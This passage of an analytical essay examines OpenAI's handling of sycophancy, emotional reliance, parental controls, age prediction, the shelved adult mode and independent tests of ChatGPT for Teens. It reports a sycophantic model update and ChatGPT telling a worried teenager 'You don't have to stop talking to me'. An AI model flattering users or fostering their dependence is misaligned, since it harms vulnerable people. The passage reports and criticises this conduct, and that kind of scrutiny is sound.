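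This is a clear account of what is wrong with sycophancy, and it fits the failed April 2025 update. But the principle is hard to apply, because a company can quickly count approving clicks and return visits but must follow people for months to learn about long-term value. Simo said OpenAI was still debating where to draw the line, and she proposed no measure. The comparison with a husband is also imperfect, because he disagrees based on his own views, while a chatbot disagrees only as far as OpenAI has trained it to. A user who dislikes the result can also try a friendlier setting.

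Simo added that OpenAI had to be vigilant about people who become attached to its models at the expense of the rest of their lives. She wrote that such cases were "extremely rare" according to OpenAI's safety research, but that they "matter deeply".

The 0.15% of users who show emotional reliance in a given week are a small proportion, but they amount to 1.2 million people, the same share as those with explicit signs of suicidal planning. The 0.15% is a share of all users, including those who open ChatGPT for a recipe or a spreadsheet. If one user in twenty came for emotional support, and all the cases of reliance were in that group, the rate within it would be 3%. These are the people for whom Simo made her July argument. The one-in-twenty figure is only an assumption, but some adjustment of this kind is necessary before anyone can call the risk rare for the people who face it.

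*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) similarly cautions that it is important to look at specific groups of users, not just at averages. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

### What the OpenAI and MIT trial can show

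The same team ran an experiment to test some of the possible causes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

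On average, participants finished the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. But the researchers did not assign how much time participants spent with the chatbot, so it is unclear whether heavier use caused these differences.

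Participants in the trial used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day on average, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. The trial is therefore weak evidence for or against harm to people who use ChatGPT for hours at a time.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people at OpenAI thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. The company's safety researchers had suggested nudging people in marathon sessions to take a break, but OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe harm. The doubts about the study were partly justified, but they were a weak reason to delay a reminder that would barely have inconvenienced users.

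### Warmth, paternalism and loneliness

One criticism of Simo's November essay is that the friendlier personalities she was promoting invite the attachment she promised to watch for. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue that designs which suggest warmth and personality encourage people to treat a chatbot as a social being. The trial only partly supports this criticism. For the same amount of daily use, people with the expressive voice were less dependent than people with plain text. But they also talked for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4, and longer use was associated with more dependence. Comparing people at equal usage would therefore miss any harm that warmth does by keeping them talking.

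The other complaint is that the safeguards patronise adults. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that can pass a sensitive or emotional message to a more careful model. After users reacted strongly, Nick Turley explained the system in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. A reader who commented on Simo's essay said it got in the way too often. The reader saw ChatGPT as something like a friend, had used it while recovering from psychological abuse, and thought it left them with more patience for other people. This is only one comment, but the detection arithmetic suggests that many people in no danger would be interrupted in the same way.

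Taking a warm model away can hurt people too. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when about 0.1% of users, or roughly 800,000 people, still used it. *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup* (Sources) quotes a man who said the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that other users tried to build their own versions. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study that found similar grief among users of AI companions after a personality update.

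Simo discussed companionship that same week in her podcast interview with Heath. "Humans are built to develop attachment to intelligence," she said, and compared it to our attachment to pets. Sources reports that she distinguished attachment from dependency. She said ChatGPT now blocks replies that encourage an exclusive relationship with AI and will not explicitly recommend major decisions that involve other people, such as leaving a spouse. That restraint makes sense when ChatGPT has only one spouse's account of a marriage, but it would be a poor response to someone who describes violence at home. Her remarks, as reported, do not cover that case.

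She also called the assumption that attachment to AI is harmful "a very privileged position" that usually comes from people with plenty of friends. She had asked her team to study whether the assumption is true. Her challenge is reasonable and extends her argument about raising the floor.

The evidence on isolated people is less encouraging than her remark implies. In the trial, participants who socialised little at the start and were assigned personal conversations had even less contact with others by the end. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a blog post, describes a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* that August, in which the people who confided most in AI companions had the lowest wellbeing, especially if they had few people to talk to. However, unhappy people may confide more in the first place, and findings about companion apps may not apply to ChatGPT. To settle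 the question, Simo's team would have to compare isolated people who use ChatGPT with similar people who don't, which the trial with MIT did not do.

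## Protecting teenagers and deciding who counts as an adult

Simo told AFP in October 2025 that if OpenAI could predict that a user was a teenager, it would give that user a less permissive model than it gave adults. She also said that she let her own 10-year-old use ChatGPT under supervision, although OpenAI's minimum age is 13. A supervising parent can read the conversation and stop it. Because a 15-year-old is more likely to use ChatGPT alone, OpenAI needs some substitute for that supervision, and it also has to identify which users are teenagers.

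In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, published in September, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. For adults he wanted as much freedom as possible without harm to others, a policy he summed up as "Treat our adult users like adults". ChatGPT should flirt with an adult who asks it to and help an adult novelist with a story that depicts a suicide, but it should do neither for a teenager. Both policies depend on knowing the user's age, because a mistake either exposes a teenager to adult material or restricts an adult for no reason.

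### The parental controls of September 2025

OpenAI released its parental controls, whose introduction Simo reportedly oversaw, on September 29, 2025, a month after the Raines sued. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), they worked like this at launch:

1. A parent invites a teenager to link their accounts, or the teenager invites a parent. The other person has to accept.
2. Linking automatically reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. The parent can turn this filter off, but the teenager can't.
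3. The parent can set quiet hours, when ChatGPT does not work, and can switch off voice, memory, image generation and the use of the teenager's chats for training.
4. If software detects signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case.
5. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out.

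OpenAI accepted that this would produce some false alarms but said it preferred them to staying silent. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) had also said that the company might involve the police in a rare emergency if it could not reach a parent.

Parents cannot read the teenager's conversations or see when the teenager is using ChatGPT, and the alerts contain no transcript. *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page current in November 2026, adds that either person can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, OpenAI notifies the parent, who loses the settings and the safety alerts. This much privacy is reasonable, since a teenager who expects a parent to read everything may confide in nobody. According to the same page, OpenAI also trains its models on a linked teenager's chats unless someone turns the setting off. Altman's ranking doesn't justify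 that default, which gives up some privacy without making the teenager noticeably safer.

### Low adoption, evasion and slow alerts

Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for families, advised OpenAI on the controls, and one of its directors called them "a good starting point" in OpenAI's announcement. A few weeks later, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers. It saw meaningful progress but advised teenagers not to use the chatbot for mental health support. In November, a second Common Sense Media (2025) assessment, done with a Stanford laboratory, found ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all unsafe for such support. The chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but still failed to recognise other conditions common among young people. Both assessments cover ChatGPT as it was while Simo ran it.

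*What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, argues that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. This argument is based mainly on experience with social media, so it is only indirect evidence about ChatGPT. But a parent and teenager must both agree to link their ChatGPT accounts, and a teenager who is hiding something from a parent has an obvious reason to refuse.

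Teenagers can also get around the controls. The institute's testers bypassed quiet hours by changing the device's time zone. This keeps the accounts linked, so the parent does not receive the notice that unlinking would trigger.

Tests of the alerts gave worse results. In July and early August 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute ran 990 prompts on an account registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them called for a crisis resource. The parent account received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message, according to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). One alert can reasonably cover many messages, so this is not a success rate of two in 541. The delays are harder to excuse, because OpenAI's target is an hour and a three-day delay could make the alert useless to the parent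 of a suicidal child. Zhu, in *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, also found delayed enforcement when she tried the controls on a simulated teenager's account for the Family Online Safety Institute.

### How age prediction works

Parental controls protect only teenagers who have linked an account, and age prediction is meant to protect the rest. OpenAI began rolling it out worldwide on January 20, 2026, with the European Union to follow a few weeks later. Anyone who gives an age under 18 at sign-up gets the teen protections immediately, so the prediction matters most for teenagers who claimed to be adults.

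A model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 based on how long the account has existed, the hours when it is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a later help page, also lists the general topics a user discusses. When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it defaults to the safer version of ChatGPT, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The estimate can change, so OpenAI may move an account it had treated as an adult's to the safer version.

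An adult whom the model has misclassified as a teenager can verify their age through the settings. Persona, an outside company, then checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. It deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. After that, OpenAI stops predicting the person's age.

In December 2025 Simo said the difficulty was finding teenagers without misidentifying adults. A 17-year-old asking for help with an essay at 10 p.m. looks much like a 19-year-old student doing the same. As with detecting distress, there is a tradeoff between errors. Unless OpenAI finds better signals, it can miss fewer teenagers only by mistaking more adults for teenagers, and vice versa.

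A good reason to err toward restricting adults is that they can correct the mistake with a selfie, while a teenager who has gained adult access has no reason to report it. But the policy inconveniences adults and reduces their privacy, and OpenAI loses some advertising revenue for each adult it wrongly treats as a minor.

### What a 12% error rate means

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had classed about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors a week would have access to the adult version. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* also concluded that the error could let millions of teenagers into erotic chats.

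The multiplication assumes several things:

- The rate still holds. NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases* specifies that the system made 12% errors "at one stage during testing", so OpenAI may have improved it since.
- The minors in the test resembled those who use ChatGPT. A sample with few 17-year-olds, or few teenagers who lie about their age, would make the system look better than it is.
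- The rate applies to all 100 million. If half of them had given their true age and the 12% described only the others, the figure would fall to 6 million.
- The 100 million is right. It is an internal estimate, and OpenAI does not know most users' ages for certain.

Even if all of this holds, 12 million is the number of minors who could have opened an erotic chat, not the number who would have.

The reports didn't say what share of adults the system misclassifies as minors, so it is impossible to judge how well OpenAI had balanced the two errors. ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, 100 million of them minors, so each 1% of adults misclassified is 8 million people. If OpenAI could halve the 12% of minors misclassified as adults by wrongly restricting another 3% of adults, it would protect 6 million more minors but ask 24 million adults for a selfie. Many people would accept that exchange,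 but a company might hesitate to inconvenience so many adults.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the system in September 2026 with accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, its testers sent about 1,000 prompts on puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework in more than 160 chats. They also said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version. The company told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that it deliberately waits for several signals and can take up to two weeks. It said that until then it applies some added protections, though weaker than those teenagers normally get.

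A seven-day test can't show that a two-week process fails, and adults running prompts all day may not behave much like a child. OpenAI has some reason not to act on a single sentence, which could be a joke or come from a younger brother using the account. But Altman had promised that OpenAI would "play it safe" when in doubt. A user who repeatedly says she is 13 and asks about middle-school homework surely creates doubt about her age, and OpenAI could apply the full protections while it decides.

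### Adult mode

The age check became more important in October 2025, when Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, through an option that came to be called adult mode. The Decoder reports that he had not warned his staff. His post came hours after OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, an outside group that advises it on healthy use. The investor Mark Cuban predicted that parents would not trust OpenAI's age filters. OpenAI responded that it was building age prediction, according to Fortune (2025).

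Altman announced adult mode and first planned to launch it in December. That month, Simo said she expected it in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (ARY News, 2026).

In January OpenAI told the council that it intended to go ahead. All eight members objected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that minors would find a way to get access and that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. One member, thinking of people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

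Better age prediction could address only the warning about minors. OpenAI could have required proof of age from everyone who wanted adult mode. This would have been much less intrusive than checking all adults, because people who did not want erotica would not have had to prove their age. But even a perfect age check would not stop lonely adults from coming to rely on the chatbot. OpenAI employees had warned of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships.

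The case for going ahead anyway is that adults are entitled to make choices that may be bad for them. Altman wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world", and adults can already buy erotic novels. But ChatGPT, unlike a novel, can answer its user, remember what he likes and adapt to keep him interested, which weakens the comparison. OpenAI also had money at stake, since Altman reportedly suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. A spokesperson said the company was training its models to discourage exclusive emotional bonds and planned to allow only text, which was closer to "smut" than to pornography. Those precautions might have worked, but OpenAI had no long-term research showing that they would.

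OpenAI postponed adult mode in early March and shelved it indefinitely later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, gives several reasons. Engineers had trouble filtering out illegal scenarios such as incest. Age prediction was still wrong about 10% of the time, but the article gives this rate for users in general, so it may not be comparable with the 12% figure for minors. Some investors thought the feature put OpenAI's reputation at risk for a "relatively small upside". OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment, which is the research that the concern about adults calls for.

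OpenAI stopped a risky feature before anyone used it, the kind of foresight Simo had said Meta lacked. But the council's unanimous objection did not stop it in January, and The Next Web suggests that the investors' doubts may have been decisive. Neither account of the shelving credits the decision to Simo. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* reports that she told staff in March to pause "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users, but the article is about the closure of the Sora video app and does not connect her remark with adult mode.

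### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, the month after Simo moved to her advisory role. It is a set of protections and features within ChatGPT that OpenAI turns on for anyone who says they are 13 to 17 or whom it estimates to be under 18. It builds on the parental controls and age prediction introduced while Simo ran ChatGPT, but the reporting doesn't show that she had a part in the launch.

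OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised break reminders, homework help that guides students towards an answer, and new parental alerts about eating disorders. It also said that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. In Ortutay's *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, said the product should be safe "even if you don't use parental controls". That goal responds to the low adoption of parental controls, although only parents with linked accounts receive alerts.

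The Youth AI Safety Institute rated the new version an "Unacceptable Risk" on October 7. It had tested ChatGPT before the launch, from July 13 to August 17, and accounts with the new teen features from August 25 to September 28. It used more than 4,000 prompts, split about evenly between the two periods. Some protections worked well. ChatGPT generally refused to give methods of self-harm or plans for restrictive eating, and it refused explicit sexual roleplay. The reviewing clinicians found much of its crisis advice sound.

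The weakness was in pointing teenagers to sources of help. The institute ran the same 201 prompts before and after the launch, on linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Its psychiatrists thought each prompt called for a crisis resource.

| What the response did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
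| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Asked a question | nearly all | 13% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is only about six responses, too few to mean much. It matters more that ChatGPT almost stopped asking questions. If a girl writes that a cut won't close and she can't tell her mother, a clinician would ask how deep it is and whether she is safe. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the teen features may not have caused these differences. OpenAI replied that its own, larger data showed more hotline information reaching users under 18. Both findings could be right, because a higher total doesn't show that the teenagers who need help are getting it. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that didn't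 need one.

The institute and OpenAI disagree most about alerts. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parents and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. An account that testers had used for weeks triggered two alerts, each within an hour of testing on one of these topics. The institute inferred that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations. OpenAI said that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which takes about three hours. It added this delay to its help page only after seeing the institute's draft.

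OpenAI's explanation accounts for only part of the pattern. The older account differed from the new ones in how long it had been linked as well as in its history, but some of the new accounts had been linked for more than three hours. One of the four invented teenagers was a 14-year-old living with an abusive father, and she needed help from a hotline or another adult. Alerting a parent like that could put a child in more danger, so the lack of an alert in her case is not obviously a failure.

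The new version also fell short in handling attachment. When a tester said her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged their concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT had given the same answer before the launch. Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, and none in three-hour sessions divided among several chats. A teenager who is starting to rely on ChatGPT could easily spend hours moving between chats like this.

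Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, as the Associated Press noted in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Any resulting bias should be towards leniency, so the funding is no reason to discount the harsh rating. The institute's main recommendation is more debatable. It wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work, and to treat all users as minors unless they prove they are adults. The second step would require hundreds of millions of adults to submit a selfie or an ID to keep using ChatGPT. But without it, a ban would rely on the same age prediction that failed the institute's test, and teenagers who lied about their age would lose the protections that do work.
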